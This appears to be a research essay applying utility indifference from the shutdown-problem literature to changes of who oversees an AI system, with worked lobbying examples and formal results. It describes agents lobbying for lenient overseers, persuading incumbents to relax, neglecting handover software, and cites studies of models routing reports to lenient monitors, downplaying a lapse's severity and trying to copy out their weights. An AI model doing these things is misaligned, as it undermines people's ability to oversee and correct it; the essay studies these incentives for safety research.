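# Utility indifference applied to who oversees an AI system

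## Why an AI system might favour one overseer over another

Utility indifference is a proposed way to stop an AI system from interfering with some event, such as a person pressing its off-switch. The designer adjusts the system's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not the event happens, which leaves it with nothing to gain by interfering. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed the idea for a case where humans want to be able to destroy an AI before it turns on them, and later work has mostly dealt with shutdown buttons. The idea could also apply to a more ordinary event, a change in who oversees the system.

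An overseer here is the person or group with authority to instruct, correct or shut down an AI system. A handover is the transfer of that authority from one overseer to another, as when a company's board appoints a new chief executive or a government department takes a system over from a contractor. If the system expects to do better under one candidate than under another, it has a reason to influence who gets the job. A limited search found no published work that develops utility indifference for this case. The published theorems are about buttons and changes of goal, and applying them to overseers is justified only to the extent that a handover resembles a button press.

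### The three-step model

The usual model of such a system is an agent that maximises expected utility. Its utility function assigns a number to each outcome. For each available action, the agent multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, adds the products, and takes the action with the highest total. Today's language models may not work like this internally. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) treats talk of what an agent "wants" as shorthand for how it acts, and that is enough here because the model is meant for calculating incentives.

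Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied shutdown with a very small version of it, which has three steps:

1. The agent takes an action, a₁.
2. The programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent receives an observation, o, that tells it which.
3. The agent takes another action, a₂.

A utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the whole sequence. The agent plans backwards. For each pairing of a₁ and o, it works out which a₂ would score highest. It then picks the a₁ with the highest expected score, given those choices of a₂. The probability of each observation can depend on a₁, which is a problem because the agent's first action can then change the probability that anyone presses the button.

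In a handover, the appointment of an overseer takes the place of the button press. The agent acts before the appointment is settled, then observes whether overseer A or overseer B holds authority, and then works under that overseer. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the observation is about a button. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a reference site for AI alignment, already states the problem in general terms. A switch changes an AI from optimising one utility function to optimising another, and the AI should preserve the switch without wanting to throw it or block it.

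The shutdown literature mostly treats the humans as a single party. In the model of Soares and colleagues, "the programmers" share one set of goals. Thornley assumes that all humans want the same things, while noting that this is false and leaving the difficulty for others. The assumption must be dropped when there are two candidates for overseer, A and B, because the agent could care which of them wins only if they differ.

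### Adopted goals and freedom of action

There are two quite different ways for that difference to matter to an agent.

The designer may have built the agent to adopt the goals of whoever is in charge. Its utility function then returns U_A, the score under A's goals, in worlds where A holds authority, and U_B, the score under B's goals, in worlds where B does. The agent does not object to B's goals and will serve B faithfully once B is in charge. But the highest achievable score is liable to be larger under one than under the other, as Arbital notes for the shutdown case. The agent then has a motive to steer towards the overseer whose goals allow the higher score. If B wants a disease cured and A wants the filing kept in order, for example, B's goals may be harder to satisfy, and the agent would favour A.

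Alternatively, the agent may have a single goal that stays the same whoever is in charge, while overseers differ in how much freedom they allow it. The agent is then predictably biased towards laxer overseers. If strictness only removes options, the best action a strict overseer permits can be no better for the agent's goal than the best action a lax one permits, so the agent never gains from the strict overseer and usually loses. However, overseers also hand out resources, so the agent could still favour a strict one with a large budget. Shutdown is the limiting case of strictness, where only one action is permitted.

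An agent may also favour other overseers over one who would rewrite its goal. Soares and colleagues explain that an agent with goal U resists a change to some other goal U* because it rates the change by U, and a future spent pursuing U* scores poorly by that measure. This holds even if the programmers meant to give it U* all along and the agent knows they did.

How worrying a bias is depends on its source. Adopted goals could favour either candidate, partly by accident of how someone wrote down the numbers, whereas a bias that comes from freedom of action works against the overseer who does the most overseeing. A real system could easily have both biases. A and B are also unlikely to come out exactly equal by chance. One of Thornley's theorems suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed, and an agent that can tell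 good outcomes from slightly better ones will presumably tell overseers apart as well.

### Lobbying when nothing compensates the agent

Suppose the agent expects a score of 100 if A gets the job and 60 if B does, and each has a probability of 0.5. The agent can lobby for A, which raises A's chance to 0.8 but lowers the agent's score by 5, whoever wins.

- Without lobbying, the agent expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80.
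- With lobbying, it expects 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55 = 87.

The agent therefore lobbies. It gives up 5 points to do so, and the extra 0.3 of probability times the 40-point gap between the candidates gives an expected gain of 12. In general, it lobbies whenever the shift in probability times the gap exceeds the points it gives up. With these figures, it would give up as many as 12.

The example is invented, but Soares and colleagues prove the same thing for shutdown. In their first theorem the agent can take a manipulative action, one that costs it something in its normal work and lowers the chance of a press. They show that there is always a threshold such that, if the score for shutting down lies below it, the agent manipulates. Their second theorem is the mirror image, with another threshold above which the agent tries to get its own button pressed. In the appointment example, holding A at 100,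 the lower threshold for B is about 83. If an equally effective campaign for B is also on offer at the same price, the upper threshold is about 117. (Soares and colleagues charge the cost of manipulation only when the button stays unpressed. On that accounting the lower threshold would be about 87.)

The agent leaves the appointment alone between 83 and 117, but the width of this band depends on the cost of lobbying. If that cost falls from 5 to 1, the band shrinks to between roughly 97 and 103. Soares and colleagues point out in a footnote that rough equality is enough when manipulation has a high cost, but that the match must be closer as the cost falls. A more capable system would probably find persuasion easier, so the margin would be thinnest for the systems where it matters most.

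If the agent adopts its overseers' goals, the figure of 60 is partly arbitrary, because adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change any choice made under it. The designer could have added 60 to U_B for every outcome, and the agent would serve B in exactly the same way once B was in post. Before the appointment, though, B would be worth 120 to the agent, and the agent would campaign for B. Under utility indifference, the designer chooses the constant so that both overseers are worth the same to the agent.

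The incentive also arises outside the expected-utility model. Thornley gives the agent three options, to leave the button alone, to try to prevent a press or to try to cause one, and proves that under fairly mild conditions an agent that prefers one outcome will act to bring it about. A further theorem shows that agents patient enough to be useful will give up something they value at an earlier time to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will give up more. For handovers, this would mean that the agent starts trying to influence the choice of overseer well before anyone announces a vacancy.

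Lobbying would target one or more people, a possibility that dates from the first work on utility indifference. In Armstrong's opening scenario, someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it defects. Armstrong observes that the AI need only take control of the explosives, the detonator or the human who will press the button. Replacing that person with someone more agreeable would also work, though Armstrong doesn't discuss this.

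Much of what an agent does to change the odds of who oversees it is harmless, however. An agent that does excellent work under A makes A look good, and A may keep the job because of it. Similarly, Soares and colleagues note that an agent might take extra trouble to build safe subsystems, which might reassure the programmers enough that they don't press the button. Their formal condition picks out actions that sacrifice something and change the probability of a press, but they acknowledge that some of these actions are innocent and that the condition misses some kinds of manipulation.

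This is partly why a plain ban on lobbying is weaker than it looks. Suppose the designer deducts 8 points for lobbying. The expected score drops from 87 to 79, below the 80 for doing nothing, so the agent stops. But A is still worth 40 points more than B, so the agent benefits from helping A in any way that falls outside the designer's definition of lobbying, as long as the expected gain exceeds the points lost in doing so. Soares and colleagues raise this objection to penalties for deception. A penalty gives the agent a reason to search for unusual ways around the definition, and they think it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is expected to fail. They would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to deceive.

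### Five requirements, restated for handovers

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, modification and shutdown by the people authorised to carry them out. They list five minimum requirements on the utility function for the shutdown case. The right-hand column below adapts these requirements to handovers and does not come from their paper.

| | Shutdown button | Handover from A to B |
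|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button. | The agent has an incentive to follow B's instructions and accept B's corrections once B holds authority. |
| 2 | It has no incentive to prevent a press. | It has no incentive to block the handover. |
| 3 | It has no incentive to press the button itself or get others to press it. | It has no incentive to bring the handover about. |
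| 4 | It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. | It has an incentive to build them only insofar as they also answer to B after the handover. |
| 5 | Otherwise it pursues its normal goal. | While A holds authority, it pursues the goal it has under A. |

The first requirement demands much more of an agent in a handover than in a shutdown. An agent that has shut down does nothing more, whereas an agent under B goes on working, possibly for years, with everything it learned under A. Even shutdown is hard to define. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent ordered to shut down halfway through putting up a building should halt the machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or spend days taking down what it has built. Similarly, in a handover, telling the agent to follow B doesn't settle what it should do with A's half-finished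 instructions when B has given no view on them.

Requirements 2 and 3 are easy to tell apart when B is due to replace a sitting overseer. If the post is vacant, helping A and hindering B are the same act, so both requirements demand that the agent have no stake in either candidate's chances. The agent may still affect those chances. For example, if a board asks for A's record, the agent's truthful answer may decide the appointment. An honest answer that the agent would have given whichever candidate it helped doesn't violate the requirements, because the requirements concern what the utility function rewards.

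The fourth has an everyday counterpart in automated jobs that the agent set up under A and that still follow A's instructions after A has gone. The fifth rules out the trivial solution of an agent so passive that no lobbying would occur.

The uncompensated agent in the example fails requirement 2, and would also fail requirement 3 if B were worth enough. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that satisfies all five requirements, and Arbital lists the switch problem as open.

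### Experimental evidence

To test whether actual models behave as if they had this incentive, researchers could let a model influence which human becomes its overseer and measure whether it tries. A limited search found no experiment that did this, though several from 2025 and 2026 come close in different ways.

AI agents did compete for authority in a game that Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran with six models in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. The agents elected a manager who could punish the others. Once the post carried a salary, every model except GPT-4o began making private deals to win or keep it. But the managers were themselves AI agents and the prize was a wage, so the result is better evidence about seeking office than about choosing one's supervisor.

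The closest evidence on whether models favour overseers who leave them more freedom of action comes from Golchin and Wetter's *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They gave four models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour and let them choose which monitor to report to. In one version, the choices were an AI monitor and three humans, a junior, a senior and a lead, and the tool descriptions differed only in the name. When the instructions demanded or rewarded use of the tools, the models sent most of their reports to the AI or the junior and almost none to the lead. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models pick the monitor they perceive as most lenient.

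Another explanation is that the models rated most of their misdeeds as minor, and offices usually send minor matters to junior staff. But Golchin and Wetter found that in a simpler version, with one AI monitor and one human, the models preferred the AI at every level of severity. In one case, a model labelled a serious lapse as low-severity and then gave that rating as its reason for not troubling a human. The leniency explanation seems better, though not by a wide margin. In either case, the models were choosing where to send a report, and their choice did not remove any monitor from its role.

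A larger study of adopted goals, So and Imas's *Loyalty Capture* (2026), had eight models advise a fictional company on whether to cut an investment, over 5,757 trials. Two sentences in the instructions told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. A separate document showed that the chief executive would collect a bonus of 250,000 dollars if operating income reached a target. The company was on course to either narrowly clear or narrowly miss that target. Being on course to miss the target rather than clear it raised the recommended cut by 8.1 percentage points of the budget when the model reported to the chief executive, against 4.3 points when it reported to the auditor. Where the cut could not affect the bonus, the expected miss made no detectable difference.

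The gap between 8.1 and 4.3 is small and statistically borderline (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test), although the comparison with the board and auditor combined is somewhat firmer. Three of the eight models showed no significant positive response to the chief executive's bonus. A follow-up on four models is more persuasive. The looming miss moved the advice by 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's own supervisor and by 4.2 when it belonged to another executive. Some models therefore seem to take on some of their supervisor's interests, despite an instruction to be objective. The study doesn't show whether they would act to keep that supervisor, because So and Imas assigned the supervisor and gave the model no say.

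There is one report of a model reacting to a change in who would control it. Software developer Simon Willison wrote in his blog summary of Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that testers once got the model to try to copy out a backup of its weights by showing it evidence that it would soon be retrained for military use by the Russian Wagner militia. The model faced a new overseer and a new goal at once, so we can't separate their effects.

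Models also fail the first requirement without favouring anyone, because an agent that hasn't noticed who is in charge doesn't follow the new overseer. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), the owner of a task withdraws approval or changes its terms while an agent is working. Without any signal of the change, every model usually carried on to an unauthorised result. A notice made this less common for all of them.

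The missing experiment would not be hard to build. It needs two candidate overseers who differ only in strictness, and a way for the model to contact the people choosing between them. Each contact must also set back the model's work on its assigned task.

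## The compensation formula applied to a board appointment

The earliest method calculates a constant that makes two overseers worth the same to the agent, and it works when nobody can influence the appointment. A later method extends this to appointments the agent could try to influence.

### An appointment decided by lot

Suppose a company's board can't choose between two finalists, A and B, and settles the matter by drawing lots. Armstrong starts from a utility function u that gives a number to every complete history of the world. He groups together the histories that are identical up to the draw. Each group, E, then splits into the histories where A wins, E_A, and those where B wins, E_B. Let U(E_A) and U(E_B) be the average of u over each part, weighted by probability. The adjusted utility function v is:

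- v = u in histories where A wins
- v = u − U(E_B) + U(E_A) in histories where B wins

The average of v over E_B is U(E_B) − U(E_B) + U(E_A), which equals U(E_A), so both results of the draw are worth the same to the agent. If A is worth 100 to the agent and B is worth 60, the adjustment adds 40 to every history in which B wins. A history that scored 70 under B now scores 110, and one that scored 50 scores 90, so the agent still prefers to do well under B.

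Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before the draw do not depend on the odds. Much of the adjustment's appeal is that the designer can make it without understanding u, which may be too complicated for anyone to follow. But somebody has to sort the possible histories into groups. Armstrong thinks humans are unlikely to manage this and that delegating it to the AI could be dangerous. The two averages must also match over any collection of groups, so he suggests that people with a cruder version of the utility function can test this as a partial check. For the board, they might compare the averages for A's wins and B's wins across all histories in which the company made a profit before the draw.

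This relies on the agent having no influence over the draw, so Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event unriggable if its probability does not depend on the agent's policy. An ordinary appointment is riggable because the agent could influence it by writing to the people who make it.

### An appointment the agent can influence

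Soares and colleagues deal with riggable events by letting the compensation depend on what the agent does. Their formula is for a shutdown button. The version below puts B's appointment in place of the button press and changes nothing else:

- U = U_A if A gets the job
- U = U_B + f_B(a) if B gets the job
- f_B(a) = E[U_A | A; a] − E[U_B | B; a]

Here a is the agent's action before the appointment. E[U_A | A; a] is the score the agent expects under A if it takes action a and A is then appointed, and E[U_B | B; a] is the score it expects under B if B is appointed instead. The first term of f_B is a bonus that makes up for losing A, and the second is a penalty that cancels the score the agent expects under B. A is the reference overseer because the compensation makes B's value equal to A's.

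The designer can calculate f_B without circularity, even though f_B depends on the score the agent expects under B, which depends on what the agent will do under B, which depends on U, which contains f_B. By the time B is in post, the agent has already taken its first action, so f_B(a) is a constant and doesn't affect any choice the agent makes under B. The designer can therefore work out the agent's behaviour under B from U_B alone and then calculate f_B. The same reasoning proves Soares and colleagues' Theorem 3, which in this setting means that once the agent observes B's appointment, it acts exactly like an agent whose goal is U_B.

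Theorem 4 concerns the agent's behaviour before the appointment. Let p be the probability that A gets the job if the agent takes action a.

1. The agent's expected value is p × E[U_A | A; a] + (1 − p) × (E[U_B | B; a] + f_B(a)).
2. Substituting the definition of f_B, the last bracket becomes E[U_B | B; a] + E[U_A | A; a] − E[U_B | B; a], which equals E[U_A | A; a].
3. The expected value is therefore p × E[U_A | A; a] + (1 − p) × E[U_A | A; a], which equals E[U_A | A; a].

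The agent's expected value no longer depends on p, so the agent won't accept any loss, however small, for an action that changes only p. Theorem 5 follows directly. Before the appointment, the agent acts exactly like an agent with goal U_A that believes B will not get the job. If A gets the job, the agent continues as an ordinary U_A agent.

In the lobbying example, the compensation is 40 whether or not the agent lobbies, because lobbying lowers both scores equally.

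| | Score under A | Score under B | Compensation if B wins | Chance of A | Value without compensation | Value with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lobbying | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.5 | 80 | 100 |
| Lobbying | 95 | 55 | 40 | 0.8 | 87 | 95 |

Compensation stops the agent from lobbying. It can also be negative. If B were the laxer candidate and worth 140 to the agent, f_B would be −40, which would cancel everything the agent stood to gain from B's laxity.

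### Lobbying that costs nothing

Theorem 4 rules out lobbying that makes the agent worse off under A. If lobbying doesn't make the agent better or worse off, both rows of the table come to 100 and the agent could do either. If lobbying has any side benefit, the agent lobbies. For example, an advertising campaign might sell more of the company's products and also happen to flatter A.

Holtman (2020) demonstrated this for a button in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. He simulated an all-knowing agent that runs a car factory and has a version of the compensation term. The agent could press its button or disable it, and Holtman varied how these actions affected production. The agent left the button alone when tampering cut output by 1 per cent for that step, and either pressed or disabled it when tampering raised output by 1 per cent. When tampering had no effect on output, the agent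 was indifferent among the three options.

Holtman's remedy is to build the button so that tampering always uses up substantial resources. This would be hard to do for an appointment, because a system that already writes reports for the board can add a persuasive paragraph about A using almost no extra resources.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) finds the same fragility in a model where an AI system can avoid the only state in which a human can shut it down. In that state, the system gets the same utility for shutting down as for continuing. If the detour slightly lowers its utility, the system doesn't take it and accepts shutdown. If the detour slightly raises its utility, perhaps because the system can reuse the button's parts, it avoids the state. In an appointment, this state would be the meeting at which the board considers replacing A, and an agent will keep that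 item off the agenda if doing so saves it any trouble.

Carey considers keeping the system exactly indifferent instead, but then its choice is often undefined. Having a human break ties doesn't help much, because the system would be tied whenever shutdown was possible, so the human would make all of its decisions in those states.

### When the compensation is wrong

Suppose the compensation falls short by e points, so that B is worth 100 − e to the agent. The agent gains by lobbying against B when 0.3e exceeds 5, or when e is above about 16.7. If the compensation is too generous by more than that amount, the agent gains from an equally effective campaign for B. The agent therefore leaves the appointment alone when B's compensated value is between about 83 and 117. This is the same band as without compensation, and it also narrows when lobbying takes fewer points.

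Holtman's factory example shows how exact the match has to be. The agent builds ten petrol cars in each step, worth 2 points apiece, until the public decides to end petrol production and presses a button. After that, a petrol car is worth −2 points and an electric car 1. The agent can instead build nine cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without compensation, it lobbied for a delay. Holtman then tried to balance the two periods by hand, testing seven values between 0.5 and 3.5 for an electric car after the press. The lobbying stopped only at 2. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

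When the agent calculated the correction itself, it did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power that Holtman reports. In another run, he scaled the correction down to 90 per cent, and the agent lobbied a little again. For the board, a 90 per cent correction would be 36 points instead of 40, and the agent would lobby if it could do so for less than 1.2 points.

A constant that is right at the start can also become wrong. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that begins indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery, which gives it much more to lose. Similarly, a large new contract might raise the agent's prospects under A from 100 to 130 without changing its prospects under B. With a fixed compensation of 40, B would still be worth 100, 30 points less than A. Lobbying for A would then gain the agent 9 points of expected value, well above the 5 it loses by lobbying.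 The compensation therefore has to be a formula that the agent keeps re-evaluating as its situation changes.

The compensation also has to use the agent's own estimates, even where they are mistaken. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress this point about probabilities. Suppose the agent expects 60 under B, but the designer knows that 80 is more accurate. If the designer corrects the compensation to 20, B is worth only 80 to the agent, 20 less than the alternative, so the agent lobbies against B. If the designer had used the agent's estimate, the compensation would have been 40 and the agent would not have lobbied. The designer therefore relies on figures from the agent that nobody else may be able to check.

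The formula breaks down when the outcome is certain. If A has announced a retirement date and B is certain to take over, E[U_A | A; a] is an average over cases that have no chance of happening, and computing it means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong warned of this in 2010. Holtman ran into it when he simulated the 2015 formula, because his agent could often predict the button press with certainty. He set the undefined value to zero, and the lobbying came back. He thought no other constant would have worked either. *Human Control* (2023), a later paper on shutdown, restates utility indifference as an algorithm and avoids the problem by assumption. Its guarantee holds only if the agent gives a nonzero probability to every instruction the human might issue.

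Holtman's own correction avoids this problem by leaving out the condition. It compares what the agent would achieve from now on by pursuing the first goal with what it would achieve by pursuing the second, regardless of the chance of a press. An agent could make that comparison for A and B even if A's farewell party were already scheduled, by calculating how much it would score if it kept serving A's goals. The agent receives this correction at the moment of the change, which matters when one handover follows another.

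### Choosing the reference overseer

With a shutdown button, the agent's job is the obvious reference, and the designer makes shutdown worth as much as the job. With two overseers, the designer can use either one as the reference. To use B, the designer adds E[U_B | B; a] − E[U_A | A; a] to U_A and leaves U_B alone, and the agent then maximises E[U_B | B; a]. Either choice removes the agent's motive to spend resources on lobbying, but the two choices lead to different work while the appointment is pending.

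For example, the agent may have two plans for the coming quarter. The first would score 100 if A gets the job and 60 if B does, and the second would score 90 or 85. The agent picks the first plan if A is the reference and the second if B is, even if the reference candidate has only a 1 per cent chance of getting the job. An uncompensated agent facing even odds would choose the second plan, which has an expected score of 87.5, against 80 for the first.

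This follows from Theorem 5, under which the agent plans as if the reference overseer were certain to stay. In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent stopped production to improve its petrol line just before the button press, although it could foresee the press exactly and never got to use the improvement. It also did not upgrade its electric line from 10 cars per step to 15 or 20, which would have been useful after the press. It upgraded only when the new line could build 25, which made electric production immediately worth more than petrol production. Holtman considers this a drawback of the method.

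In a company, such an agent would sign a five-year lease in A's final week if the lease suited A. It would not spend an hour on briefing notes for B unless they also helped with A's work. It would also neglect the procedures for the handover itself.

The incumbent, A, is still the natural default reference, since the fifth requirement is that the agent pursue A's goal while A holds authority. That argument is weak if A is only an interim appointee, and it fails if the post is vacant. Making a candidate the reference would let that person's goals direct the agent's work before they were appointed. Holtman leaves policy makers to decide who may press a stop button, and observes that an agent's owners may profit from behaviour that society wants to stop. Setting the reference creates a similar conflict of interest, particularly if the person who sets it is also a candidate.

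A compromise would be to match both overseers to a weighted average of the two. With weights of one half, the plans above are worth 80 and 87.5, so the agent picks the second plan whatever the odds. But the average depends on the units of each utility function. Dividing every number in U_B by 10 would not change anything the agent does under B. Yet it would change the averages to 53 and 49.25, and the agent would switch to the first plan. A single reference avoids this, because U_B then has no effect on the agent's choices before the appointment. Arbital discusses a similar mixture for an off-switch, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and finds that it leads to distorted bets. (A single reference distorts bets as well.)

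### Boards with many members

The published formula distinguishes two cases, pressed and unpressed. A board of five drawn from 20 candidates has 20! / (5! × 15!) = 15,504 possible compositions. If one of them is the reference board, R, then each other board, k, needs its own compensation term:

f_k(a) = E[U_R | R; a] − E[U_k | k; a]

That makes 15,503 terms for each action, or about five times as many if it matters who chairs the board. Soares and colleagues add in a footnote that when the agent takes many actions and makes many observations, the compensation needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. If the agent makes ten decisions before the appointment, with three options each time, there are 59,049 sequences of decisions and over 900 million terms.

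Members' effects on a board are not additive, so giving each of the 20 candidates a term and adding up the five that apply generally gives the wrong compensation. If the board votes by majority, for example, one strict member makes no difference beside four lax ones but decides the outcome when the others split two against two. However, if only the members' strictness affects the agent, the 15,504 possible boards reduce to six types, with between zero and five strict members. The number of terms is therefore less of an obstacle if somebody can identify the few features of a board that matter to the agent. Leaving out any of these features causes errors in the compensation. Even if the errors are small on average, the agent can exploit them if one board's term is too generous and it can steer the appointment towards that board without losing more than it gains.

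In the simplest setting, one term can cover every board except the reference board, R. The theorems of Soares and colleagues allow "pressed" to stand for any set of observations, including "any board but R". To calculate the term, the agent would still have to forecast the probability and value of every other board, but it would have no motive to spend resources on lobbying before it learned the result.

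A single compensation term can fail if the agent learns about the appointment in stages. Suppose the reference board is worth 100 and its two equally likely replacements, C and D, are worth 90 and 50. Their average is 70, so the single term is 30. When the shareholders dismiss the old board without naming a new one, the agent receives the 30 points, which makes C worth 120 and D worth 80. If the agent can raise C's chance from 0.5 to 0.8 by giving up 5 points, it lobbies for C, because the expected gain is 12 points before subtracting those 5. Separate terms of 10 for C and 50 for D would have made both worth 100, so the agent would have had no reason to lobby. Real appointments usually proceed in stages, with longlists, shortlists and interviews, so separate terms or frequent recalculation would be necessary.

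### Influencing an overseer who stays

The compensation formula depends on distinguishing a pressed button from an unpressed one, but control over an AI system can shift without a formal change in who holds authority. A board might delegate daily supervision to a deputy, or come to rely on an adviser who drafts all of its instructions. Because the board's members are the same, the formula still treats A as holding authority and adds no compensation. If the deputy approves requests more readily than the board did, delegating raises E[U_A | A; a], and the agent has a reason to encourage it.

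The designer could define the overseer as whoever actually exercises control, regardless of the official record. But the agent's utility function would then need a test for actual control, and the agent would gain from any case the test misjudged.

The agent doesn't even need a deputy to persuade the incumbent. The compensated agent maximises E[U_A | A; a], which it can raise by making A more lenient. Suppose a persuasion campaign lowers the agent's expected score by 5 points whoever gets the job, but also adds 8 points under A. Its expected score is then 103 under A and 55 under B.

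- Without compensation and at even odds, the agent expects 0.5 × 103 + 0.5 × 55 = 79. This is less than the 80 for doing nothing, so it leaves A alone.
- With compensation, f_B rises to 103 − 55 = 48. The agent expects 103 whoever wins, against 100 for doing nothing, so it goes ahead.

In this example, compensation creates the incentive to make A lenient. An uncompensated agent discounts the benefit of a lenient A by the chance that A will be gone, so it would try to influence A only if the chance of A staying were above 62.5 per cent. A compensated agent counts the benefit in full, because if B takes over, it receives credit for the leniency that A would have shown. The scheme therefore removes the agent's reason to influence who gets the job but increases its reason to influence the person who has it.

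This is clearest for an agent with one unchanging goal, which benefits from any freedom that A allows. For an agent that adopts its overseer's goals, it depends on how the designer defines U_A. If U_A records what A wanted when the agent started work, the agent gains nothing by changing A's mind, but if U_A follows what A currently wants, the agent can raise its score by persuading A to want something easier. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous*, a forum post, argues that a superintelligent system obedient to a human leader would have both the means and the incentive to do this, since it must model the leader closely to follow instructions. The post compares such a system to recommendation algorithms, which both serve and shape users' preferences. The comparison shows that preferences can shift in this way, but it is weak evidence about what an obedient agent would try to do.

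Shutdown researchers don't generally claim that indifference prevents this. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), indifference methods neutralise some of the incentives around shutdown but fail to ensure honesty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats non-deception as a requirement separate from the shutdown problem. The guarantee in *Human Control* assumes that indifference is enough to keep the human vigilant, which is in doubt if the agent benefits from a relaxed overseer. Holtman also acknowledges that an agent can meet all his requirements and still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

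The formula could in principle cover persuasion if the designer treated a strict A and a lenient A as two different overseers. With the strict A as the reference, the agent would gain nothing from A becoming lenient. But the designer would need a measure of strictness that the agent couldn't influence, and the formula would need more terms for each shade of opinion on each board. The agent would also lose any reward for persuading A honestly, for instance by pointing out that a safety rule is obsolete and holds up the work. It would point this out only if doing so didn't reduce its utility.

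## Why the compensation does not protect the handover mechanism

After a new overseer is chosen, someone has to transfer accounts and reset permissions, and the AI system has to recognise the new overseer's instructions. The AI may maintain some of this handover mechanism itself. The compensated agent has no motive to spend resources on influencing the appointment, but it also won't spend any on maintaining the mechanism. This unwillingness is called the preservation failure here. Soares and colleagues proved that it occurs with shutdown buttons, and their proof also applies to handovers, which they did not discuss. Some later work does not address the problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, for instance, expressly sets aside the repair and preservation of safety measures.

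### Theorem 6 and the heavy machinery

Soares and colleagues imagine an AI starting a construction project. The heavy machinery will run on software the AI has yet to write, and the AI could write it so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button. This would take a little extra time and computing power. The compensated agent won't do this, even if its shutdown goal severely penalises machines that keep running after a press.

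Theorem 6 is the general result. To apply it to a handover, write v_A(a) and v_B(a) for the two expected scores in the compensation formula, E[U_A | A; a] and E[U_B | B; a]. Suppose the agent can either maintain the handover machinery or neglect it, and that both of these differences are greater than zero:

- ε = v_A(neglect) − v_A(maintain), the cost of maintenance under A
- δ = v_B(maintain) − v_B(neglect), the cost of neglect under B

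The agent then chooses neglect, however small ε is and however large δ is, because by Theorem 4 the compensated agent's expected value is v_A(a), which does not contain δ.

The compensation equals v_A(a) − v_B(a). If the agent neglects the handover mechanism, v_B falls by δ and v_A rises by ε, so the compensation rises by δ + ε. The δ cancels the loss in v_B, and the ε leaves the agent better off by that amount even if B takes over.

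This is hard to repair because the formula is meant to make the agent plan as if A were certain to stay (Theorem 5), and such an agent has no use for B's machinery. Armstrong and O'Rourke list a seamless change of reward among the aims of indifference methods. By this they mean that the agent acts as if it did not anticipate the change, and an agent that acts this way does not prepare for it.

Soares and colleagues see a direct conflict between their fourth requirement, on subagents and successors, and their fifth, on pursuing the normal goal. They leave open how much an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. They think "as much as it takes" would be a poor answer, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

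### Neglected handover software

Suppose a company's AI maintains the software that transfers control to a new overseer, B. The software stores the list of people whose instructions the AI accepts, along with the keys that verify their identities. Maintaining it lowers the AI's score by 1 point, whoever becomes overseer. If the AI neglects it, the software fails, B's instructions never reach the AI, and the AI scores 0 under B.

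| | Score under A | Score under B | Compensation if B wins | Value without compensation, at even odds | Value with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 99 | 59 | 40 | 79 | 99 |
| Neglect | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

The uncompensated agent would rather A stayed, but it looks after the software in case B gets the job, as long as B's chance is above 1 in 60. The compensated agent neglects the software even if B's chance is 99 per cent.

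Freezing the compensation at 40 would solve the problem in this example, because neglect would then be worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0 + 40) = 70, well below the 99 for maintenance. But the designer has to recalculate the compensation whenever the agent's prospects change, as in the earlier example of the new contract, and this recalculation reimburses the agent for neglect. Giving the two goals fixed weights would also make the agent value maintenance, but would distort its bets.

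In these figures, A places no value on maintenance. If A cared about an orderly succession and valued the work at 2 points, maintenance would be worth 101 under A and the agent would do it. A conscientious incumbent can therefore fix the problem by asking for the work and checking it. But the mechanism then depends on the person it may remove, who could have the least interest in seeing it work.

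### Formal appointment and effective control

The formula compensates the agent for an event that the designer has to specify. One option is the board's formal appointment of B. Neglecting the software doesn't change the chance of that event, but it deprives B of real control. The compensation rises from 40 to 100 to cover the loss, so neglect scores higher, 100 to 99, as in the table.

The designer could instead define the event as B gaining effective control of the system. If the board appoints B but the software fails, the event has not happened, and the agent continues to pursue A's goals. Neglect makes the event less likely, perhaps impossible, but by Theorem 4 the agent is indifferent to how likely the event is. Maintenance is worth 99 to the agent and neglect is worth 100, so it again chooses neglect.

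Adding a separate compensation term for the case where B is officially the overseer but lacks control wouldn't help, because each term brings the agent's value up to v_A, and v_A is higher when the agent neglects the handover mechanism.

Effective control looks like the worse of the two definitions. Under formal appointment, the agent takes on B's goals as soon as it learns of the appointment (Theorem 3), so it has a motive to repair the software. The score of 0 under B therefore assumes damage that the agent can't undo, such as the loss of a key that only A could have renewed. If the agent could rebuild everything in an afternoon, B would lose little. Under effective control, the agent never takes on B's goals, so it has no motive to repair anything and continues to work for someone who has left.

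The one exception arises under the effective-control definition, which counts the cases where B has the title but no control towards the agent's expected score under A. If the board responded by cutting off the agent's computing power, so that the agent scored less than 98 in those cases, the average at even odds would fall below 99 and the agent would maintain the software. It would do so to protect its work for A, however, and a backup power supply that the board couldn't switch off would serve that purpose just as well.

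### Subagents that answer to the former overseer

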